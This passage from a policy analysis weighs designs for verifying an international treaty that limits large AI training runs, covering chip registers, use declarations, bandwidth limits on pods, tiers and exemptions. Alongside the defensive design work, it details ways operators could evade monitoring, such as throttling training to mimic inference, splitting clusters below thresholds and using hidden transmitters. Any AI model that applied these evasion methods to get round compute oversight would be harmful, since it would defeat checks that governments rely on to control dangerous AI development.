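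The article argues that monitoring AI compute raises the same problem. Its proposed monitoring channels require what it calls *filterability*, meaning that evidence a state is keeping to the agreement (the compliance signal) must be separable from the state's secrets. Inspectors' promises to ignore what they see are not enough, so technical design and institutional rules have to separate the two.

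Suppose a verifier attaches a power meter to the example cluster to look for undeclared training. At two readings a second, the meter takes about 15.6 million readings in 90 days. Under the treaty, the verifier needs to know only whether the readings show signs of an undeclared run. A sealed box could analyse them on site, report yes or no, and erase the readings.

The operator would want to open that box to be sure that it sends nothing else, but the verifier would want to keep the operator away from it to prevent tampering. One solution is for the verifier to supply several identical boxes. The operator picks one at random to be installed under seal and takes another apart.

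Even a well-filtered answer can reveal something when a rival combines it with other information. The War on the Rocks article gives the example of outages, which could show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could also compare the monitoring data with satellite images, hiring and publications to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. It could store the data and reanalyse them later with better AI systems, so the inspected state cannot know how much it is revealing.

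Capability-based declarations need less filtering than use-based ones because the number of chips at a site is the evidence of compliance, and the verifier has little else to remove. Evidence about a training run is much harder to separate from the laboratory's work, because the facts that confirm the run's size also indicate fairly well how far the laboratory has progressed.

### Restrictions that follow a declaration

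A declaration that takes little work to make can still burden operators if it brings other duties. The most disruptive duty in the plan by Scher and colleagues is moving chips to a shared facility. This would apply to clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents, while sites with more than 10,000 could usually stay where they are.

Moving from one secure building to another would hardly affect a cloud company. A hospital that analyses patients' scans on its own servers would have to send the scans over a network to a site it does not control. It might then need new privacy agreements and a backup for when the connection fails. A university might lose a machine that students use to learn how to run a cluster.

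Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could reduce the burden on owners by buying their chips, or by subsidising electricity for those who place them in a monitored facility. They do not estimate what this would cost, though they accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. If 1,000 clusters had an average of 300 H100-equivalents each, buying all the chips at the 2025 price of about $31,000 would cost $9.4 billion. A government could afford that, but a hospital that sold its chips would still need replacement computing.

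The operators who bear the greatest burden under this plan therefore pose the least risk individually. The drafters included them because a cheater could use many small clusters together. This concern is weaker for a hospital than for an anonymous company that has just bought 100 chips, but the plan treats both alike.

### Lost investment

There is little evidence that declarations would deter or displace investment, and most of it comes from a related argument about export controls. In January 2024 the Bureau was considering whether to restrict Chinese customers' use of American cloud services. In its comments, SIIA (2024) warned that overly broad controls would harm the global standing of American cloud providers, because foreign customers already worried about depending on American technology.

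Microsoft opposed sweeping controls and asked the Bureau to target specific organisations instead, such as companies already on American restriction lists, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024). That approach spares ordinary customers, but it cannot support a declaration regime, because a verifier would learn nothing about clusters whose owners were not already under suspicion.

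The industry groups and the companies both had sales to protect, and neither comment measured a loss. Declarations also differ from customer controls because they do not stop anyone from buying computing. The argument would apply to declarations if a foreign bank feared that inspectors could see its work on an American cloud and chose a provider outside the agreement.

Customers could move to many other countries if only the United States required declarations, but they would have few places to go if nearly every country with large data centres joined an agreement requiring them. The MIRI draft would also restrict chip exports to countries outside the agreement, making it less attractive to move there. A wide agreement could still discourage some projects altogether, such as a university cluster just above the threshold. Those losses are hard to measure because the clusters are never built.

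### Whether use-based rules are cheaper

Use-based rules affect fewer operators. If 300 sites have at least 10,000 H100-equivalents and 20 of them are training above the limit, a capability-based rule requires 300 declarations and a use-based rule requires 20. Even if each of those 20 took ten times as long to prepare, the use-based rule would require a third less work in total. If the threshold were 100 H100-equivalents and 7,500 sites met it, the use-based rule would require 97% less.

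The opposing argument is that the 20 operators would have to disclose much more valuable information, including all their training code and data under the MIRI draft. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $56 million at the illustrative price, so a leaked method that halved the computation would save a rival $28 million on a single run, while the Bureau's 333 hours cost about $50,000. A few leaks could cost more than the paperwork of hundreds of ordinary operators, and a laboratory that feared leaks would have a reason to hide its runs.

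The saving that a use-based rule offers everyone else also depends on the verifier taking their word. If a hospital says that its cluster only analyses scans, and the verifier wants proof, the hospital must produce records or admit inspectors even though it had nothing to declare. A capability-based rule does not remove that cost, because a list of chips does not show what they are used for. If the verifier checks claims about use, a capability-based rule mostly adds the cost of compiling the list, which is the cheapest part for an operator with an accurate inventory. If the verifier does not check them, the use-based rule is far cheaper for operators, but a cheat loses nothing by making a false claim.

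## Rules that combine the two tests

An agreement can require operators to declare sites based on their hardware, then set how closely the verifier watches each site based on its use. The operator of the example cluster would have to register its 20,000 chips whatever it says they are for. A false claim about their purpose could change which checks the operator faces, but could not keep the cluster off the list. A university with a small cluster would also have to register, but inspectors might rarely visit. Several detailed plans for verifying AI agreements work this way, though they sort sites differently.

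### Excluding what cannot train, then checking the rest

In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, the verifier locates the AI chips, excludes all the computing that could not support a large training run, then checks that nobody is using the rest for such a run. The exclusions avoid checks on people who pose almost no risk, such as the owner of a home computer, and leave the verifier more time for everyone else.

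The verifier can exclude a site because of the type of chips it has or because it has too few. To judge the type, Scher and Thiergart would use the definition of an advanced chip in US export controls, which leaves out most gaming graphics cards and most ordinary processors. Inspectors would visit to confirm what the operator reports.

Excluding sites with few chips is riskier, because several of them can train one model together. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a state could spread a run that needs 100,000 H100s over 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Even if that made the run 30% more expensive, a government intent on cheating could easily afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. Scher and Thiergart hope that watching only the world's 50 largest data centres might be enough, but think a verifier will more likely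 have to watch many more. They doubt that it could safely exclude even sites with a few hundred chips.

For the sites that remain, the verifier can use compute accounting, re-run samples of the declared work or take measurements from outside. Outside measurements are easy to manipulate. If chips average 40% utilisation in training and 20% in inference, for example, a cheat could make training look like inference by slowing it to 20% utilisation, and the run would take only twice as long.

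Scher and Thiergart's remedy is to give inspectors temporary access to the code. The inspectors watch the chips run an approved workload and record its power use and network traffic. Afterwards the verifier needs only to measure power use and traffic, and asks to see the code again if they drift from the recorded pattern. But every major change to the operator's software requires a new recording. The inspectors would also learn valuable secrets, so they might have to live on site for a time with limited contact with home.

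The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a similarly hopeful assessment of verification in general. It concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment.

### Different checks for different sites

Article VII of the MIRI draft applies the same idea to clusters already on the register. All of them are subject to continuous on-site verification, but the treaty's technical body can vary the methods based on how likely a cluster is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security.

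Scher and colleagues suggest that a data centre that trained frontier models before the agreement might need more monitoring, because it could contribute most to a prohibited run. Intelligence agencies and armed forces may run sensitive computing facilities that exceed the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents but have nothing to do with AI, and may not want any monitoring at all. The draft offers them more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for the inspectors they do admit. An earlier version, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, allowed different treatment for both kinds of facility but did not spell out these concessions.

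The two grounds conflict when a military cluster runs AI models, because it is both sensitive and likely to do AI work. The draft does not say which should prevail. Scher and colleagues insist that the verifier must still establish that sensitive sites are not doing dangerous AI work, so the verifier should check these sites differently but hold them to the same standard. That would be hard today. They write that owners could probably bypass remote monitoring on current chips, which is why they rely on people and cameras on site. Until automated checks improve, the verifier would have to accept weaker evidence from sensitive sites or order them to switch off.

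Governments could also abuse the concession by moving ordinary AI clusters onto military bases. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities because it would make verification much harder. An agreement could discourage this by refusing the concession to any cluster that moved to such a site after negotiations began.

### Physical limits that make a purpose claim true

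A physical limit can make a claim about a cluster's purpose true by leaving the hardware unable to do the restricted work efficiently, whereas most checks only test the claim. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes controlling where hardware goes and modifying its design as two ways to govern AI through hardware. Limits on the links between chips apply to the network, so they require neither new chips nor changes to existing ones.

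Scher and Thiergart consider pods, which are tightly linked groups of 128 chips, and calculate how slow each pod's link to the outside would have to be. They base their figures on Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-weight model that Meta trained using pods of this size.

When a model is trained across pods, each pod usually processes its own batch of text and calculates how to adjust every weight. The pods then combine their results before starting the next batch. At two bytes per weight, each pod has to send about 810 gigabytes and receive the same amount. Llama's pods did this every 6.2 seconds, which is 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.

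Serving a chatbot requires far less traffic. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one. Scher and Thiergart estimate from published speeds that a pod could read about 40,000 tokens per second, which amounts to 85 kilobytes per second. Ordinary training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic as text inference.

Better training methods narrow this gap. In experiments, pods have trained separately for 125 steps or more between exchanges, and other researchers have compressed the exchanged data about 117-fold. Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheater could combine both methods, each cutting traffic 100-fold, which would reduce it to 13.1 megabytes per second. They set the limit about 100 times lower than that, at one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second, so that a run across pods would take about 100 times longer.

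| Traffic in or out of one pod | Rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes per second |
| Training with much less communication | 13.1 megabytes per second |
| Suggested limit | 125 kilobytes per second |
| Text inference | 85 kilobytes per second |

A cheat could instead divide the model's layers between the pods, which would then pass on intermediate results for each token. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 pods working this way would process about 12.5 tokens per second under the limit. Even if compression made this a hundred times faster, the run would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

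The verifier would enforce the limit with special network equipment, cameras and occasional inspections, and would not need to see any code. It might also have to enclose each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone (about 500 megabits per second) could carry nearly five times the traffic that the improved training methods need.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Link limits seem to fit best under the infrastructure-based approach, but they depend on oversight because somebody has to monitor the cables.

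#### Loading the model

At one megabit per second, loading Llama's weights into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a switch that opens the fast link occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. Pods could exchange training results then, but they would have to train for about 28,000 steps between exchanges, compared with 125 to 500 in the experiments. If the switch opened only for incoming data, the operator could still load models but could not quickly send out training results.

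The window would still allow some kinds of reinforcement learning. A pod needs little bandwidth to send out trial answers as text, and it could receive updated weights every 48 hours while a smaller, unrestricted cluster did the training. That is about 45 updates in 90 days. Scher and Thiergart accept that link limits may fail if generating data with finished models comes to account for most of the cost of training.

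Link limits also don't stop a pod from training by itself. A pod of 128 H100s would need about two and a half years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but only 90 days to reach 10^24. An agreement with a 10^24 limit would need smaller pods, which serve large models less efficiently.

#### Images and video

A limit designed for text makes image and video services expensive. Suppose a picture takes up one megabyte, about as much as 900 text answers of 500 tokens each. The pod would need 8 seconds to send it, so its 128 chips could deliver only 450 an hour. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, each picture would cost 57 cents. A five-megabyte video clip would cost $2.84.

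Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to solve this problem. Many pods could handle only text, and those that produce images or video could accept closer oversight instead. The limit could also apply only to data leaving the pod, so a chatbot could still read users' photographs but not produce images. Scher and Thiergart think losing some image services may be acceptable when the stakes are high. But link limits would effectively ban video generation, so a company that sells it would have to choose closer checks.

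#### If distributed training improves

Distributed training could improve by about another hundredfold before the suggested limit stopped slowing it. A tenfold improvement would cut the slowdown from 100 times to about 10, so the example cluster's 6-day run would take two months instead of 19 and could fit between two quarterly reports. The verifier could tighten the limit only as far as text inference allows. Compressing tokens to one bit each would permit a tighter limit by cutting a pod's text traffic to about 5 kilobytes per second.

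The experiments behind the assumed savings date from 2023 and 2024. The best-controlled tests of less frequent exchanges used models with at most 1.1 billion weights, less than a three-hundredth of Llama's size. The methods may work less well on large models, or researchers may have improved them since. The MIRI draft would restrict research on distributed training that could let developers work outside monitored facilities. Parties to an agreement without such a restriction would have to review its link limits regularly.

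A state that left the agreement could also restore the fast links within days. Scher and Thiergart see this as a weakness but also as an advantage, because governments may be more willing to accept a limit they can reverse.

### Tiers, notices and exemptions

The size of a cluster can determine how much its operator has to do. The size boundaries can be based on conversion time, as in this illustration for an agreement that prohibits unapproved runs above 10^25 FLOP.

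| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | More than 3 years | None, unless the chips belong to a larger group |
| 100 to 1,300 | 3 years to 89 days | Registration, a yearly update and occasional spot checks |
| 1,300 to 10,000 | 89 to 12 days | Also a stated purpose, notice before it changes and a quarterly summary of use |
| Above 10,000 | Less than 12 days | Also continuous measurement, with either link limits or full compute accounting |

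An operator with fewer than 1,300 H100-equivalents could not finish a prohibited run between two quarterly reports. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, each boundary would have to be a tenth as high. The weather service with 2,000 H100s would then move into the top tier.

Tiers can also spread the work over time. Scher and colleagues discuss bringing in clusters of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30 days. This would give intelligence agencies time to improve their searches, but states would have longer to hide smaller clusters.

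#### Notice of a change of use

If operators must give notice before changing a cluster's use, an unannounced switch is itself a violation. Inspectors who find that a chatbot cluster has stopped serving users then don't have to prove that it was training. The MIRI draft similarly requires 14 days' notice and approval for moving chips. Fourteen days' notice of a change of use would give the verifier time to reach the example cluster before a 6-day run began.

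The rule needs a tolerance, because demand for a chatbot rises and falls every day. A fixed number of chips, added up over a rolling period, would be better than a percentage, which would allow more training on larger clusters. On the example cluster, 5% is 1,000 chips, which would need 116 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, but on a cluster of 100,000 it is 5,000 chips, which would need 23 days. In a cluster with link limits, the operator would have to change the network before it could train efficiently, and the cameras might record the change even if nobody sent a notice.

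#### Exemptions that lapse

An exemption for a hospital or weather service should expire unless the operator renews it. It could last a year, for example, and renewal could require a short statement of what the cluster did. If the operator forgets to renew, the site would return to the ordinary duties of its tier. Regulators should not presume secret training, because a missed form is weak evidence of it.

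Hardware could enforce a similar rule. Scher and Thiergart describe licences that let a chip work for a set time or number of operations. A regulator renews a licence if the chip's records match the operator's declarations. On the example cluster, a licence would have to expire in less than 6 days to prevent a complete 10^25 run between renewals. Such licences require secure hardware that would take years to develop and install. Whoever issues them could also switch off a hospital's computers, by accident or during a political dispute.

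#### Light duties for documented civilian work

Some operators can use public records to show what their chips are doing. Suppose the weather service publishes four forecasts a day, each of which keeps all 2,000 chips busy for four hours. That leaves eight hours a day, in which the chips could do about 5×10^24 FLOP over 90 days, half the limit. The verifier could confirm this by timing one forecast and counting the published ones. Over a year, the spare capacity would exceed the limit, so the service would still need an occasional check.

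Restricting the chips' numerical precision could provide further assurance. The MIRI draft lets the technical body do this to distinguish AI from other work. An H100 performs 64-bit operations at about a thirtieth of its 8-bit rate, so if the service's chips could do only 64-bit work, they would need nearly five years instead of 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. The verifier would need a reliable way to enforce the restriction, and a weather service that forecasts with AI models could not accept it.

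### Four designs on five cases

Suppose again that an agreement prohibits unapproved training runs above 10^25 FLOP. The drafters could choose among four designs:

- *Capacity only*: operators register every cluster of 100 H100-equivalents or more, and inspectors count the chips.
- *Use only*: developers declare training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and nobody keeps a register of hardware.
- *Capacity plus presumption*: operators register the same clusters, and unexplained compute counts as training unless they prove otherwise.
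- *Tiers with use checks*: operators register the same clusters and have the duties listed in the table of tiers.

The cloud provider in the comparison has 50,000 H100s and 300 customers, the largest of whom rents 3,000 chips. In the last case, the operator of the example cluster has declared an approved training run on 10,000 of its chips and says the rest serve a chatbot. It secretly uses 4,000 of those chatbot chips for a month to train another model, which takes just over 10^25 FLOP.

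| Case | Capacity only | Use only | Capacity plus presumption | Tiers with use checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example cluster running a chatbot | On the register, use unknown | No declaration | Must document 94% of its compute | Link limits or full compute accounting |
| Weather supercomputer, 2,000 chips | On the register, use unknown | No declaration | Must document 36% | Light checks against published forecasts |
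| University, 200 chips | On the register | No declaration | On the register, needs no usage records | On the register, rare spot checks |
| Cloud with 300 customers | On the register, customers unknown | Only customers who admit to a large run | Provider must document 97% | Checks on the largest customers |
| Concealed run at a declared site | Misses it | Probably misses it | Catches it only with very accurate records | Link limits make it impractical |
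| Main burden | Inventories at thousands of sites | Disclosure by a few AI laboratories | Detailed records at every large site | Equipment and inspectors at the largest sites |

The percentages cover one quarter and assume 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation.

For the example cluster, a use-only rule is the least burdensome while the operator is honest. If the operator switched to secret training, the verifier would have 6 days to notice and would not know which address to watch. The capacity-only register would provide the address but no sign that the cluster's use had changed. The presumption would give the verifier a reason to ask about that use, but a chatbot company that deletes its users' prompts may struggle to document 94% of its work. Under the tiered rule, a company that serves only text could accept link limits and keep its prompts private.

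The weather supercomputer could reach 10^25 FLOP in 58 days, so ignoring it, as the use-only rule does, involves some risk. The presumption would require little at first, but over a full year the service would have to document 84% of its compute. Its published forecasts would account for only about two-thirds, so it would also need records of what the chips did between forecasts. The tiered rule would normally require less, with a quarterly summary to compare with the forecasts and an occasional check.

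The university's 200 chips would need 19 months to reach the limit. Even if it kept no records, its unexplained compute over a year would be about 6×10^24 FLOP, so the presumption could not count against it unless it shared a run with other sites. Every design except the use-only rule requires it to provide an inventory, which is a small burden and gives the verifier a more complete list to compare with chip deliveries.

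The cloud provider does not know what most of its customers compute, but the presumption would make it answer for them and leave it an allowance of only about 2.6%. A customer needs about 1,300 chips to finish a prohibited run in a quarter, so under a tiered rule the verifier could use the provider's rental records to question the few customers that rent more and ignore most of the 300. The customer with 3,000 chips could finish in 39 days. This approach would miss a developer that rented small blocks through several front companies, unless the provider also looked for customers with shared owners or payment details.

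The designs differ most on the concealed run. The run does not change the number of chips, so a capacity-only rule cannot detect it. Under a use-only rule, inspectors may visit to check the approved run, but they have no mandate to examine the chatbot. The presumption could catch the concealed run because it takes about 6.7% of the cluster's possible compute, and the allowance is 6.4%. But the excess is so small that ordinary errors in the records could hide the run, and the operator might also invent records of users' requests.

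Under the tiered rule, the chatbot's chips would sit in pods with slow links. The hidden run would have to be spread across about 31 pods, and the slow links would stretch a month's work to about eight years. To avoid that, the operator would have to tamper with equipment monitored by cameras. If the chatbot also produced video, its pods could not work under the limit, and the verifier would have to go back to checking records. Power measurements would help less here than at a site that only does inference, because the approved run would itself produce the power pattern of training.

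An agreement could make mixed sites like this one easier to check by requiring operators to put approved training and link-limited inference in separate halls.

The tiered design is also harder for the verifier to run than the others. The verifier needs staff who understand networks, power measurements and rental records, and a procedure for settling disputes over which tier a cluster belongs to. The other designs require fewer skills because the verifier needs to know less about what happens inside each site.

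### Splitting, exemptions and fairness

Any boundary between tiers gives operators a reason to stay just below it. An operator with 12,000 chips could divide them among ten sites of 1,200, each in the second-lowest tier. One site alone would need 96 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, but all ten together could reach it in about 10 days, or longer if the links between them were slow.

The MIRI draft forbids states to disperse or reassign chips to escape the definition of a covered cluster, or to rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring. It also lets the technical body order a state to consolidate its chips into fewer places. These rules help only if someone notices that a cluster has been split up. Adding up all the chips a company controls would reveal a split made openly, and sales records might reveal one made through subsidiaries.

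Drafters can also weaken the incentive to split chips across sites by having inspectors choose individual chips at random, rather than sites. An operator with 12,000 chips would then expect the same number of checks whether they were in one building or ten. However, splitting the chips would still let the operator avoid the top tier's continuous measurement.

The lowest boundary is harder to defend. A hundred unregistered sites with 99 chips each could in theory reach 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days. So many small sites would work together much less efficiently, but even a run ten times slower would finish in four months. As with hidden clusters of any size, the main safeguards are whistleblowers and records of chip sales.

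#### Exemptions that grow

Exemptions tend to multiply because each one benefits a group that will defend it. The MIRI draft allows exceptions for any activity that the head of the technical body considers safe. Some could permit supervised runs above the 10^24 FLOP limit, while others would create a presumption that the body will approve a smaller run. The draft sets no expiry date for any of them.

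Expiry dates would matter because the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. Either country could keep a permanent exception in place by vetoing its removal, whereas an exception that expired after a year would continue only if both agreed to renew it. Requiring renewal could also harm honest users, since one government could block a medical exception to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute.

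Renewing exemptions also takes staff time. If 1,500 sites had exemptions and each review took two days, the verifier would need about 14 full-time reviewers. A smaller staff might approve every renewal without checking it, which would be little better than granting permanent exemptions. Reviewing a random sample in depth would be a better use of the same staff.

#### Unequal treatment

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different checks for different clusters could make the agreement less viable if governments saw them as unfair. Tiers based on size would fall mainly on American companies, because five of them own most of the world's AI compute. China might object if inspectors examined its civilian clusters more closely than American military sites.

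Rules based on measurable facts are easier to defend than lists of favoured sites. Every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents could face the same duties, and every operator could choose between link limits and full compute accounting. This choice still favours some companies, since the cheaper option is open to a firm that sells only text but not to a rival that generates video.

Sensitive sites are harder to treat equally because each government decides what it considers secret. One possible solution is to let both countries keep the same number of chips off limits to foreign inspectors. If the verifier had no other checks on those chips, the quota could be no more than about 300 H100-equivalents to keep each country below 10^25 FLOP of unmonitored training in a year. A large military supercomputer would exceed that many times over, so the two governments would also have to agree on automated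 checks that both trusted.
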